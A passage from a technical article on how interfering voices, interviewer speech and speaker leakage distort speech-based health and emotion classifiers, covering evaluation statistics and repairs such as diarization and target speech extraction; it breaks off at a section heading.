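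These studies used words, but the interviewer's audio can also predict the diagnosis. In *Influence of the Interviewer on the Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease*, Pérez-Toro, Bayerl and colleagues (2021) report 78% accuracy on ADReSSo from the interviewer's speech alone and 85% from both speakers. Liu and colleagues got 61.3% from ADReSSo's silence, so the room probably accounts for only part of the 78%. Some of the rest may come from the patient's own voice, because *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* found that the dataset's record of who spoke when was wrong in many files.

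### When the interviewer is responding to the patient

An interviewer-only score above the baseline may reflect how the interviewer responds to the patient rather than an accident of the dataset. A clinician may speak more slowly to a patient who struggles to answer, or more softly to one who seems sad. AUCD's *The Psychologist as Interlocutor in ASD Assessment* (2014) summarises a study of 28 autistic children in which features of the psychologist's voice predicted the severity of the child's symptoms.

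Such a cue could work in a new clinic with new patients, so it can be valid evidence about the patient's condition, but it comes from the clinician's behaviour. A tool that relied on it might partly repeat the clinician's existing impression while appearing to confirm it independently. The cue would also be missing when the woman answers a recorded question alone at home, and if her brother spoke gently to her, the tool might label her depressed. Even a correct label is wrongly attributed to the patient's speech if the interviewer's voice caused it. Diarization can remove the interviewer's speech if it separates the speakers accurately.

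In *Atypical connectivity aids conversation in autism*, Jasmin, Martin and Gotts (2023) tested whether a classifier could also identify autistic participants from the experimenter's words. They recorded 115 conversations between an experimenter and 39 young men and teenage boys, 19 of them autistic. The classifier used 81 measurements of word use, such as the number of pronouns. It was right for 74% of participants when it used their own words and 59% when it used the experimenter's, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.13).

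Other studies could easily copy this control, but the result doesn't prove that the experimenter behaved the same way with everyone. With 39 participants, 59% means 23 correct answers, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 73%. The study also used only transcripts, so the experimenter's tone of voice could have differed between the groups without affecting the result.

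### The same speaker in training and testing

A classifier can also score well by recognising speakers from its training data. If a depressed woman's speech is split between the training and test data, the network can learn her voice in training and repeat her label in testing. Researchers call this speaker leakage.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the effect of having the same speakers in the training and test data on DAIC-WOZ. They set aside 38 of the 189 participants and used half of each one's speech as the test set. One training set had 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. The second had the same number, but 714 of them came from the unused halves of the 38 test speakers' interviews.

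A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model classified depression with 97.65% accuracy when its training data included some of the test speakers' speech (speaker leakage) and 58.74% accuracy when it did not. In the full dataset, 133 of 189 people are not depressed, so the model without leakage probably did worse than always answering "not depressed", which would be right about 70% of the time. With leakage, the model's embeddings could also be used to identify which of the 38 people was speaking in about 91% of segments. Training the model to hide the speaker's identity lowered that figure to 67%, but its accuracy on depression was still 94.78%.

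Each participant gave only one interview, so the two halves also shared a room, a microphone position and a mood. The experiment can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the session. A test of follow-up screening would need recordings of the same people on different days, including some whose depression had lifted between recordings, because a model that had memorised their voices would still label them as depressed.

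Leakage is common in this field. Sha, Qualter and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Detection*, re-examined 25 studies of depression detection from speech and found that 12 had data leakage or were at high risk of it. They also tested a simple classifier that copied the labels of the most similar recordings. Sharing speakers between training and test data raised its sensitivity from 42% to 60%, but its overall accuracy only from 65% to 67%. Its accuracy ranged from 50% to 76% across 50 random seeds, and only one of the 25 studies had used more than one seed.

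The autism study also has a form of leakage. Jasmin and colleagues tested each conversation with a classifier trained on the other 114, which normally included two more conversations with the same participant. This could have raised the 74%, and perhaps the experimenter's 59%. The leakage affects their significance test less, because they shuffled the diagnoses between participants and repeated the same procedure, so the comparison scores had the same leakage.

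Speech makes such shortcuts easy because a person's average pitch and loudness are very stable. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) calculated four such averages for each DAIC-WOZ participant, separately for each half of the interview. The averages from the two halves had correlations between 0.84 and 0.996, but none of the averages had a correlation stronger than 0.044 with depression severity. These averages are therefore much better for recognising a participant than for detecting depression.

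## Scoring the test and reading the result

A tester who reduces a test's labels to one accuracy figure can miss a serious failure. Suppose a tester checks a depression screen using 100 recordings of women with depression and 100 of women without it. The tester mixes a depressed person's voice into each recording, keeps the developers' threshold, and gets a definite label every time.

| Measure | Clean | With second voice |
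|---|---|---|
| Depressed women detected (sensitivity) | 85 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms among the other women | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Accuracy over all 200 recordings | 87.5% | 80% |
| Share of positive results that are right, at 5% prevalence | 31% | 14% |

Accuracy falls by only 7.5 points, although false alarms triple. The five extra detections offset some of the extra false alarms, and half of the recordings come from depressed women, which is far more than a clinic would see. The last row corrects for this with the prevalence, the share of people screened who are depressed:

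share right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

At 5% prevalence, 50 of every 1,000 people are depressed and 950 are not. On clean recordings, the screen would flag about 43 of the 50 depressed people and 95 of the 950 others. With a second voice in every recording, it would flag 45 of the depressed people and 285 of the others, so about six of every seven positive results would be wrong.

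The rise in sensitivity is not an improvement, because the second voice has made the screen a little more likely to label people depressed in general. A screen that labelled everyone depressed would have a sensitivity of 100%.

Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, recommend combining the two kinds of error into an expected cost, with each kind weighted by how much it matters. They divide this by the expected cost of the best program that ignores the recordings, so a score of 1 means the classifier is no better than that program. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the invented screen scores 0.34 on clean recordings and 0.67 with the second voice. If the two errors count equally, it scores about 2 even on clean recordings, because never flagging anyone would produce fewer errors.

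The tester then replaces the second voice with music at the same level, as a control like the one in the VOiCES recordings, and gets 12 false alarms. Music adds 2 false alarms where the second voice added 20, so the other 18 are specific to speech. This subtraction assumes that music covers the woman's voice about as well as speech does, which the tester still has to check.

### Counting the labels that changed

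Every mixture has a clean twin, so the tester can count how many labels changed as well as comparing totals. For the 100 women without depression, the counts might be:

| | "Depressed" with second voice | "Not depressed" with second voice |
|---|---|---|
| "Depressed" when clean | 8 | 2 |
| "Not depressed" when clean | 22 | 68 |

The second voice flips 22 labels to "depressed" and 2 the other way, which gives the net rise of 20. Totals alone can hide such changes. If eight labels had flipped in each direction, the screen would still have produced 10 false alarms, but 16 women would have received a different result because someone else was talking.

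McNemar's test checks whether the flips favour one direction. It ignores the 76 labels that stayed the same. If the second voice had no overall effect, each of the 24 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

z = (22 − 2) / √(22 + 2) ≈ 4.1

A value beyond about 2 in either direction is unusual for a fair coin. For small tests, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the "mid-p" version, which uses the coin-toss probabilities directly and counts the observed split at half weight:

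p = 2 × [P(0) + P(1) + ½P(2)] ≈ 0.00002

P(k) is the probability that exactly k of 24 tosses come up heads. Fagerland and colleagues calculated exact error rates for 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, and the mid-p version never wrongly indicated a difference more than 5% of the time. The traditional exact version was so conservative that it often missed real differences. For one study of 21 children, the exact version gave p = 0.070 and mid-p gave 0.039, so the choice can matter.

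Sensitivity needs the same test. If 9 depressed women's labels changed to "depressed" and 4 changed from it, the rise from 85 to 90 would have a p-value of about 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance. The claim about speech needs its own test, which pairs the second-voice version of each recording with its music version.

### Resampling speakers and second voices

McNemar's test treats the 100 pairs as independent, but they are not if several recordings come from the same woman. If her clean score is close to the threshold, her classification will tend to flip every time.

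*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compared patients' answers with those of their relatives, had the same problem because each pair of people answered many questions. The study used an adjusted McNemar test. For the screen, let d be one woman's net flips divided by her number of recordings. The statistic is then:

χ² = (sum of d over all women)² / (sum of d² over all women)

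Suppose the 100 recordings came from 20 women, five from each. If the net rise of 20 came from four women whose labels flipped on all five recordings, χ² would be 4 and the p-value about 0.046. If each of the 20 women contributed one net flip, χ² would be 20 and the p-value below 0.00001. The ordinary test gives 16.7 in both cases.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the effect could be. If the 100 pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the rise in false alarms would run from about 11 to 29 points. For dependent recordings, testers usually bootstrap the interval. They draw a new test set from the existing one many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result each time. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) draws whole speakers instead of single frames, 1,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results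 as the interval.

Resampling clips individually can make the confidence interval far too narrow. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated two speech recognisers with a known difference in error rate. When errors were strongly correlated within blocks of 30 utterances, the 95% intervals contained the true difference 41% of the time if single utterances were resampled, and 96% of the time if whole blocks were. On real meeting recordings, resampling each speaker's utterances together made the interval about twice as wide.

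The second voices need resampling as well. If the tester used only five, one for each of a woman's recordings, a single gloomy voice could cause most of the 22 flips, and the finding would mainly describe that voice. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) studied data with this crossed structure, such as films rated by customers. The method draws rows and columns separately and keeps the cells where they cross. Here the tester would draw 20 women and five voices, with repeats allowed, and use the mixtures that pair them.

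According to Owen's formulas, resampling the 100 mixtures individually would understate the variance due to differences between women by a factor of about 5, and between second voices by a factor of about 25. The pigeonhole method slightly overstates the variance in large datasets, which is the safer error. But resampling can't show how a sixth voice would affect the result, so a tester with limited time should add voices before adding clips.

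Rerunning the test with new pairings also helps. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (2026), which audits audio-language models, kept 192 target clips and their SNRs fixed and redrew the two background sounds five times for each. Among answers that were correct with both the old and the new backgrounds, 10.8% failed a check of the supporting evidence with the old backgrounds and 10.6% failed with the new ones, so the failures did not depend on an unlucky choice of backgrounds.

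### Fixed and retuned thresholds

The invented screen used the same threshold for every recording. Choosing a new threshold for the recordings with a second voice could have cancelled any shift shared by all their scores, and most of the problem might have disappeared from the report. A woman using the screen at home can't make that correction, because she doesn't know that her brother's voice has shifted her score and the screen doesn't detect the shift.

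The equal error rate includes this retuning. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove that changing the scores cannot affect the equal error rate if their order stays the same. Adding a constant to every score keeps the order the same. In the invented test, such a shift would leave the equal error rate between 10% and 15% in both conditions while false alarms tripled. Ferrer and colleagues therefore advise against using the equal error rate or the area under the curve to evaluate any system that gives its users a decision.

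A detector can have a moderate equal error rate and still be useless at the threshold it actually uses. Zhou and Wang's detector of synthetic speech had an equal error rate of 0.21% on data like its training data and 11.2% on a collection called In-the-Wild. With the threshold carried over from the first dataset, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in In-the-Wild and accepted 0.3% of the synthetic speech. The two collections differ in much more than background noise, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of noise itself.

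Recalibrating without labels is risky. Zhou and Wang tried one method that reduced the average of the two error rates on In-the-Wild from 39.5% to 24.4%. But on another dataset, where 96% of the clips were synthetic, the same method accepted every synthetic clip because it assumed the two classes were about equally common.

Results at a retuned threshold can still help explain a drop in performance if the tester reports them beside the results at the fixed threshold. *QBFF* (2026), which also concerns synthetic speech, calculates the error cost at a fixed threshold and the lowest error cost that any threshold could achieve. The difference is the part of the error cost that comes from keeping the threshold fixed. For the screen, the tester could raise the threshold until the second-voice recordings again produce 10 false alarms. If the screen still detects about 85 depressed women, the second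 voice has mainly shifted the scores. If it detects only 60, the second voice has made the two classes' scores overlap more, and no threshold will separate them as well as before.

The best-threshold figure is optimistic when the tester chooses the threshold and measures the result on the same few recordings. In *Quantization-Based Score Calibration for Few-Shot Keyword Spotting with Dynamic Time Warping*, learned embeddings at an SNR of 6 dB had an F-score of 50.7 on the data used to choose the threshold and 18.7 on new data with the same kind of noise. Each keyword occurred only about 12 times in each set, and small errors in the threshold caused large losses.

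### Pooled error rates

Pooling the conditions also hides failures. If a test contains 900 clean recordings of women without depression and 100 with a second voice, false-alarm rates of 10% on the clean recordings and 30% on the others give a pooled rate of 12%. The pooled rate depends mostly on how many recordings of each kind the tester happened to make.

In *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) found that pooling also distorts the threshold used to calculate an equal error rate. In one example, pooling two collections of speech gave a threshold of −3.78. Replacing one of them with a third moved the threshold to 1.95. Pooling all three gave −3.67, because the largest collection dominated.

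Their alternative, bona fide cross-testing, scores the groups separately. They paired nine types of genuine ("bona fide") speech, including audiobooks, meetings and interviews, with the output of 164 speech synthesisers. They calculated an equal error rate for each of the 1,476 pairs, then reported the average and the worst result for each type of genuine speech.

This breakdown exposed differences that a pooled score would have hidden. The detector with the lowest worst-case errors had an average equal error rate of 3% on clean audiobooks, 7% on meetings recorded with headsets and 14% on meetings recorded with one distant microphone. With the hardest synthesiser, its rates in the same three conditions were 43%, 73% and 90%, where anything above 50% is worse than guessing. The other two detectors did equally well with either kind of microphone.

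Cross-testing solves the pooling problem, but each of the 1,476 equal error rates has its own threshold, whereas a bank's detector uses one threshold for all callers. A tester can use the same breakdown and fill each cell with the two error rates at the fixed threshold. For second voices, the rows could be classes of target speaker and the columns could be kinds of second voice. The report should include the result for the worst column with its confidence interval, since the worst of many small groups looks bad partly by chance.

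### How a poor model can look robust

Some studies measure robustness by how little performance changes when noise is added. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*, used one measure of this kind and a second one to keep it in check. They trained 40 models of different designs and sizes to recognise short commands, first on clean speech and then on noisy speech. Let x and y be a model's accuracy on familiar and on noisy or unfamiliar recordings after clean training, and x′ and y′ the same after noisy training. For one model:

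F = (x′ − x) + (y′ − y)

R = |x − y| / |x′ − y′| − 1

Baranger and Maison calculate two scores and average each over the 40 models. The first, which they call fairness (F), is the total gain in accuracy. The second, robustness (R), depends only on how much the gap between the two conditions has shrunk.

A model can therefore get a high R by doing equally badly on clean and noisy speech. Suppose a model scores 95% on clean speech and 75% in noise, and after retraining it scores 60% on clean speech and 59% in noise. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 1, so R is 19, although the model is worse in both conditions and F is −0.51. A model that guessed every answer would have almost no gap and a very high R.

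Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. Training with environmental noise gave an R of 30.41 on unfamiliar speakers from a collection called Common Voice, while two other kinds of noisy training gave only 0.90 and 2.20. F for the environmental-noise models was −0.06, so they had become slightly less accurate overall. The researchers interpret the high R as greater robustness, but R is an average of ratios, and a few models whose two accuracies happened to be almost equal could account for most of it.

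The invented depression screen could pass in the same way if it produced 30 false alarms both with and without the second voice. A report should therefore give the error rate in each condition as well as the difference between them.

The same experiments show why the test sounds must be new to the model. After training with two kinds of noise, R was 4.38 on the noises used in training, 2.95 on other recordings of the same kinds, and 0.65 on a different noise collection. A developer who has trained a screen with added voices should likewise test it with voices from people who were not in the training data.

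### From a pattern of errors to its cause

The same rise in false alarms can have several causes, which need different fixes. Each row of the table gives the most likely explanation for a pattern, another that would produce the same pattern, and a further test run that could tell them apart.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Rival explanation | Run that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors follow the second voice's class | Misattribution: the second voice's own score enters the result | The depressed second voices came from noisier or different recordings | Use new voices matched for level, sex and microphone; also add only the silent parts of the original voices' recordings |
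| Errors rise with any speech | The model never learned whose speech counts, or relies on a cue such as overlap or short pauses | Speech hides the target's voice better than music does | Add noise with the second voice's spectrum and rises and falls in loudness; also play the voice only in pauses |
| Errors rise with any sound | General sensitivity to noise | The mixing program made the target speech quieter or clipped it | Run the clean files through the same program with the added sound set to zero |
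| All outputs drift to one class | The sound shifts every score in the same direction | The model falls back on one class whenever it is unsure | Compare the raw scores: a shift keeps their spread, while a fallback pulls them together |
| Positives appear when the target is silent | Misattribution | The model labels the room's background, or gives the target class to empty recordings | Remove the second voice and keep the background |

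In the invented test, the result with music already makes the third row unlikely as the main explanation. Repeating the test with second voices from people who are not depressed would separate the first two rows. About 28 false alarms would suggest that any added speech causes the problem. If there were only about 13, the more likely cause would be the second speaker's class, and the tester should also check the microphones.

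The third pattern can still contain a few misattributions, so it helps to count those separately. *MS-Bench* (2026) did this for systems that transcribe conversations and label the speakers. Recordings with worse sound quality tended to have more errors in the words, but sound quality was only weakly related to errors about who was speaking. Those speaker errors were more common near a change of speaker. When noise causes the errors, moving the same sound between speech and pauses, as Kovalev and Manocha did, can show whether the classifier depends on what happens in the pauses.

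Classifiers often show a fallback class even on clean audio. In *VocalAffectBench* (2026), a test of emotion recognition with seven possible labels, audio models answered "neutral" 45.3% of the time, and 578 of their 1,089 errors were "neutral". If such a model answers "neutral" more often when a bystander is chatting calmly, it may be falling back on that label without using the bystander's voice at all.

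Positives on recordings where the target speaker is silent point to misattribution only if the background alone produces none. The silence-only runs of Jouaiti and Ma suggest that the sound of a room can be enough to predict the label. Silent-target recordings also favour models that rarely output anything, so the test needs other recordings where some output is correct. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tests the speech recogniser on 1,810 clips of silence, music and other sounds, where the correct output is nothing. It adds clips of synthesised speech containing the phrases under test, so that a model can't get the best score by outputting nothing.

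### What a pass permits one to claim

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the classifier has passed. Suppose the two extra false alarms with music came from five flips to "depressed" and three away from it. The mid-p value is about 0.51, so there is no evidence that music does harm. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 7.5, and the clinic described earlier could accept a rise of at most about two, so the test is too small to show whether the classifier meets the clinic's limit.

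The screen passes only if the whole interval lies below a limit the tester set in advance. Medical statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* describes versions for paired data that cover both measures, and a depression screen should also have to pass on both misses and false alarms. With a limit of two percentage points and about 8% of labels flipping, the tester would need nearly 800 women without depression, even if equal numbers of labels flipped in each direction. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with recordings that contain no target speech. If the screen returns no findings on 100 independent recordings of this kind, the true rate of false findings could still be as high as about 3%.

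A pass applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose a screen is tested at its published threshold on women answering the same question at home, with one English-speaking bystander 20 dB quieter than the target speaker. If the bystander raises the false-alarm rate by no more than two percentage points, the tester can report that result for those conditions, but can't claim that other people's voices don't affect the screen. A louder bystander, a second bystander, a conversation in Spanish, a new threshold or a new version of the model would each need a separate test.

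## Repairs and how to retest them

A developer whose classifier fails the test can change how speech is recorded, how the audio is processed, how the classifier is trained, or when it gives a result. Each change addresses only some of the causes described earlier and can introduce errors the original classifier didn't make.

### Recording conditions and microphones

The simplest repair is to keep the second voice out of the recording. An app can prompt the woman to close the kitchen door and hold her phone closer. Outdoors, sound pressure roughly doubles each time the distance to the talker halves, though a room weakens this effect somewhat. Moving the phone from 60 to 15 centimetres from her mouth could make her voice up to 12 dB louder in the recording, while her brother's voice from the next room hardly changes. In a telehealth call, the software can record each person's microphone as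 a separate channel, which keeps the clinician's voice out of the patient's channel but not the voice of anyone sitting beside the patient.

A closer microphone also picks up more breath and changes the loudness, which may shift the scores of a classifier trained on recordings made at arm's length. To check this, the developer can record people in a quiet room with two phones at once, one close to the speaker and one at arm's length. The recordings differ only in distance, so their scores should match.

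Devices with several microphones can do more, because a voice reaches each one at a slightly different time. A program called a beamformer combines the channels so that sound from the target's position adds up and sound from elsewhere partly cancels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Channel Speech Enhancement for Cocktail Party Speech Emotion Recognition*, put a beamformer and an echo-reduction filter in front of an emotion classifier. They simulated the array recordings by adding other speakers, noise and echo to clips from IEMOCAP. The table gives unweighted accuracy (another name for unweighted average recall), on which guessing would score 25%.

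| Processing before the classifier | Unweighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Echo reduction only | 57.2% |
| Beamforming only | 63.9% |
| Both | 66.2% |

Four single-channel systems scored between 55.6% and 58.3%, so most of the gain came from having several microphones. The advantage was smaller on unfamiliar material. When Chen and colleagues applied the same front end to mixtures made from online videos, it scored 37.4%, against 34.6% for the best single-channel system.

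A beamformer can also aim at the wrong person or fail to separate two people in the same direction. Having the two people swap seats would reveal the first problem, and placing the second voice directly behind the target would reveal the second.

### Diarization before classification

Diarization works out who spoke when, so that the classifier can receive only the target speaker's turns. A typical program cuts the recording into short pieces, computes a speaker embedding for each, and groups pieces with similar embeddings. A further step decides which group belongs to the target speaker. This repair prevents a second voice from entering the average when people take turns. It can't separate two people who talk at once, because it only selects stretches of time.

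In *Machine Learning-Assisted Speech Analysis for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease*, Di Cesare, Perpetuini and colleagues (2024) used diarization to separate participants' voices from that of a researcher without the disease in phone conversations. They report 100% accuracy for this step. One of their classifiers then correctly labelled 90% of the test samples as coming from a Parkinson's patient or a healthy person, where guessing would give 50%. They argue that the researcher's healthy voice would otherwise have biased the results. This is plausible, but they didn't run the classifier on the undiarized calls to measure the bias.

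The 90% is also weak evidence about new patients. The test had 40 samples, drawn at random from recordings of only 37 people, so the same person's speech was probably in both the training and test data. The calls were also easy to diarize because they had no background noise and a known number of speakers. The grouping method, k-means, always returns the number of groups it is set to return. If a developer sets it to two and the woman is alone in her kitchen, it will split her speech into two groups.

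Psychiatric interviews are harder. In *Role-guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings*, Colonel, Katzman and colleagues (2026) used standard programs to transcribe and diarize 48 sessions, and a language model to decide which speaker was the clinician. They then silenced the clinician's turns. Annotators found remaining clinician speech in 39 of the 48 sessions, with a mean of 23.4 seconds per session and a median of 7.5. The sessions averaged almost 42 minutes, so the mean is about 1% of a recording, but the annotators didn't count short responses such as "mmhmm". They also didn't measure how much of the patient's speech the program had deleted by mistake.

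#### How a diarization error becomes a classification error

The usual measure is the diarization error rate, which *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) defines as:

error rate = (false alarms + missed speech + speaker confusion) / total speech

The error rate has three parts, each measured as a length of time. False alarms add noise to someone's turns, missed speech shortens them, and confusion attributes one person's speech to another. Only confusion puts a second voice into the target's results, so two programs with the same error rate can harm those results very differently.

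The harm also depends on how much the target talks. Suppose a consultation contains ten minutes of speech and the program attributes 10% of each person's speech to the other.

| Patient talks for | Clinician talks for | Error rate | Clinician's share of the "patient" audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 10% | 14% |
| 1 minute | 9 minutes | 10% | 50% |

In the second row, the program keeps 0.9 minutes of the patient's speech and adds 0.9 minutes of the clinician's. In the earlier averaging example, a woman whose own frames scored −0.2 changed label once the second voice filled 9% of the frames. The clinician's share in either row could therefore be enough to mislabel her, and patients who say little are affected most.

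If the program separates the voices well but confuses their roles, the classifier scores the clinician instead of the patient. The usual error rate doesn't count this mistake, because it is calculated after matching the program's unnamed groups to the real speakers in whichever way fits best. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) diarized 1,108 primary care visits and assigned the roles with a model that was 95% accurate on correctly diarized data. Labeling whoever spoke most as the patient would have worked poorly, since providers spoke more than patients on average.

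Clinical recordings may be generally difficult to diarize. *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* (2025) compared eight systems and found consistently higher error on clinical speech (33.38%) than on general speech.

To find out how much diarization contributes to the classifier's errors, the developer can run the classifier twice on the same recordings, once with speaker turns marked by the diarization program and once with turns marked by a person. Any differences between the two sets of labels come from the diarization. The report should also give the second voice's share of the kept audio, separately for each class of patient.

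### Target speech extraction

Target speech extraction can help when people talk at once. It takes the mixed recording and an enrolment sample of one speaker, and produces a new audio file that should contain only that speaker's voice. This reduces both masking and the second voice's contribution to the average.

Mi, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Two-stage Framework for Robust Speech Emotion Recognition Using Target Speaker Extraction*, published an early test of this with an emotion classifier. They mixed IEMOCAP clips with another person's audiobook speech at about 0 dB. The enrolment sample was one neutral sentence from the target speaker.

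| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Unweighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | Clean speech | 71.6% |
| Clean speech | Mixtures | 46.0% |
| Mixtures | Mixtures | 53.9% |
| Clean speech | Extracted speech | 49.5% |
| Extracted speech | Extracted speech | 63.4% |
| Mixtures, together with the extractor | Mixtures | 68.3% |

The competing voice lowered the original classifier's score by about 26 percentage points, and extraction alone recovered fewer than four of them. Mi and colleagues attribute this to distortions that the extractor adds, which were absent from the clean speech used to train the classifier. Training the extractor and the classifier together recovered most of the loss. It also made the extracted speech cleaner, so the resulting 68.3% reflects both better extraction and a better-adapted classifier.

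Other tasks seem to tolerate extracted speech better. Rao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Target Speaker Extraction for Overlapped Multi-Talker Speaker Verification*, reduced the equal error rate on mixtures from 22.67% to 10.40% with extraction alone, and to 7.77% by also training the verifier on extracted speech. In Yang, Taherian and colleagues (2025), *Elevating Robust Multi-Talker ASR by Decoupling Speaker Separation and Speech Recognition*, a recogniser trained only on clean speech got 5.1% of words wrong when a strong separation program processed the audio first. Emotion recognition may depend on finer details that extraction damages, or the extractor in the emotion study may have been weaker.

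In a separate experiment, extraction worked less well when the two speakers were of the same sex. It improved the ratio of target speech to distortion by only 1.1 dB for same-sex pairs, compared with 5.2 dB for different-sex pairs. A classifier trained on extracted speech scored 56.0% on the same-sex pairs and 61.3% on the different-sex pairs. Training on same-sex mixtures without extraction gave 54.8%, so extraction added only 1.2 percentage points for these pairs.

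None of these results shows whether the errors followed the second voice's emotion. In the experiment on speakers' sex, the second voices came from a collection of emotional speech, so Mi and colleagues could have grouped the errors by the second voice's emotion, but they left this for future work. The errors that remain at 68.3% might be ordinary degradation, or the classifier might still be labelling the second speaker's emotion.

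#### Following the wrong speaker

*Target Confusion in End-to-end Speaker Extraction*, which traced many wrong-speaker outputs to poor embeddings inside the extractor, proposes two fixes. The first adds a penalty during training that pulls embeddings of the same speaker together and pushes those of different speakers apart. The second checks the output against enrolment samples of both people. If the output seems to be the other person, the program subtracts it from the mixture:

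corrected output = mixture − first output

Together, the fixes raised the average improvement in the speech-to-distortion ratio from 12.9 to 13.9 dB. The subtraction works only if the recording contains exactly two voices and no noise, because everything else stays in the result. It also needs a sample of the brother's voice, which a screening app is unlikely to have. If the check is mistaken, the subtraction replaces the right voice with the wrong one.

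Training can also include artificial speakers. You, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for End-to-End Speaker Extraction*, made them by resampling and rescaling real voices, and this reduced confusion on two collections of mixtures.

A newer method doesn't need the brother's sample. *Speaker-Consistent Grounding for Confusion-Resilient LLM-Based Target Speech Extraction* runs one existing extractor once and another four times, using a different part of the enrolment sample each time, to get five candidate outputs. A separate speaker recognition network then picks the candidate most similar to the sample. The wrong-speaker error rate fell from 6.87% to 0.75% without noise, and from 18.95% to 10.46% with noise. The method spoiled fewer than 0.2% of the outputs that had clearly been right.

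Choosing among five candidates requires five extractions instead of one, and noise remains a problem. In about a third of the clearest wrong-speaker errors in noise, none of the five candidates was right, so better selection couldn't have corrected those errors.

The same paper tests an extractor that generates new speech instead of filtering the recording. In noise, without the repair, its output sounded more like the wrong speaker in only 1.7% of trials, but its words were closer to the wrong speaker's in 12.8%. Checking only the voice would therefore miss most of these errors. Generated speech is also risky for a depression screen, because the model may have invented some of the pauses and pitch that the screen measures.

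#### Returning a bystander when the target is silent

Most extractors learn only from recordings in which the target speaks, so they return somebody's speech even when the target is silent. Delcroix, Kinoshita and colleagues (2022), in *Listen only to me!*, measured this on 3,000 noisy mixtures of two people. They processed each mixture three times, using an enrolment sample from each speaker in turn and then one from a third person who wasn't in the recording. When given the absent person's sample, the ordinary extractor produced output about as loud as it did for the people present.

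The researchers compared two fixes. In the first, 10% of the training examples used a voice sample from someone who wasn't in the recording, and the correct output was silence. The second left the extractor unchanged but computed an embedding of its output. If this embedding differed too much from the sample's, the program replaced the output with silence.

| System | Failed extractions when the target talks | Failed or wrongly silenced | Equal error rate for detecting an absent target |
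|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extractor | 3.4% | No check | No check |
| Trained on absent targets | 8.6% | 13.4% | 11.6% |
| Output checked against the sample | 3.4% | 10.5% | 8.9% |
| Same check, extractor trained on more speakers | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Training the extractor on clips without the target more than doubled the failures when the target was talking, because the extractor sometimes silenced the target. The separate check rejects some good extractions, which raised the share of unusable results from 3.4% to 10.5%. *Context-Aware Query Refinement for Target Sound Extraction* (2025) describes this check as a way to handle absence without harming extraction, which is true only of the audio the check accepts.

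The developer can choose the balance of errors by adjusting the check's threshold. In a depression screen, a wrong rejection usually means recording the answer again, while accepting a bystander's voice can produce a false finding, so the threshold should be stricter than the equal-error threshold. A longer enrolment sample also helps. With 15 to 20 seconds, the best system's equal error rate approached 5%. These rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the thresholds using the test recordings.

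The targets in that study were absent from the whole recording. When a target only pauses, for example while her brother talks, an extractor that processes speech as it arrives can lose track of her voice. *Beyond the Stability–Plasticity Frontier in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) tested an extractor that continually updated its description of the target's voice. During a 16-second absence, that description drifted away from the enrolment sample, and it had not recovered when the target returned. The paper's own method suppressed the output by 17.2 dB while the target was absent, or by 7.8 dB when it was trained without a penalty for that output. A classifier that evens out loudness could still amplify what is left after a 17 dB reduction and score it.

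Developers can measure this directly. *Dialogue-Based Streaming Audio-Visual Target Speaker Extraction with Predictive Dialogue Information* (2026) reports how often an extractor correctly suppresses its output when the target is silent and someone else is talking. It gives separate results for speech from the target's conversation partner, who would be the clinician here, and from an unrelated third person, who would be the brother.

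#### Where extraction stands

The 2026 survey *Multimodal Target Speaker Extraction* concludes that current methods reduce confusion in simulated tests but do not guarantee the right choice between unfamiliar speakers with very similar voices. It treats recognizing that the target speaker is absent as a separate ability from extracting their speech, and calls for systems that abstain or ask for clarification when they are unsure.

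The survey also reports that when the emotion in the enrolment sample differed from that in the mixture, the average improvement in one test fell from 14.1 to 12.4 dB. This matters for classifiers of mood and emotion. If a customer enrols while calm and later calls in a rage, the extractor may do worse on the recordings that an anger detector is supposed to catch. The retest should pair enrolment samples with mixtures in different moods, and compare the extraction failures for angry and calm targets.

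A sample that contains the brother's voice can also lead the extractor to pick out his voice. Some methods take the sample from parts of the recording where voices don't overlap, but they depend on diarization to find those parts.

### Training on mixtures

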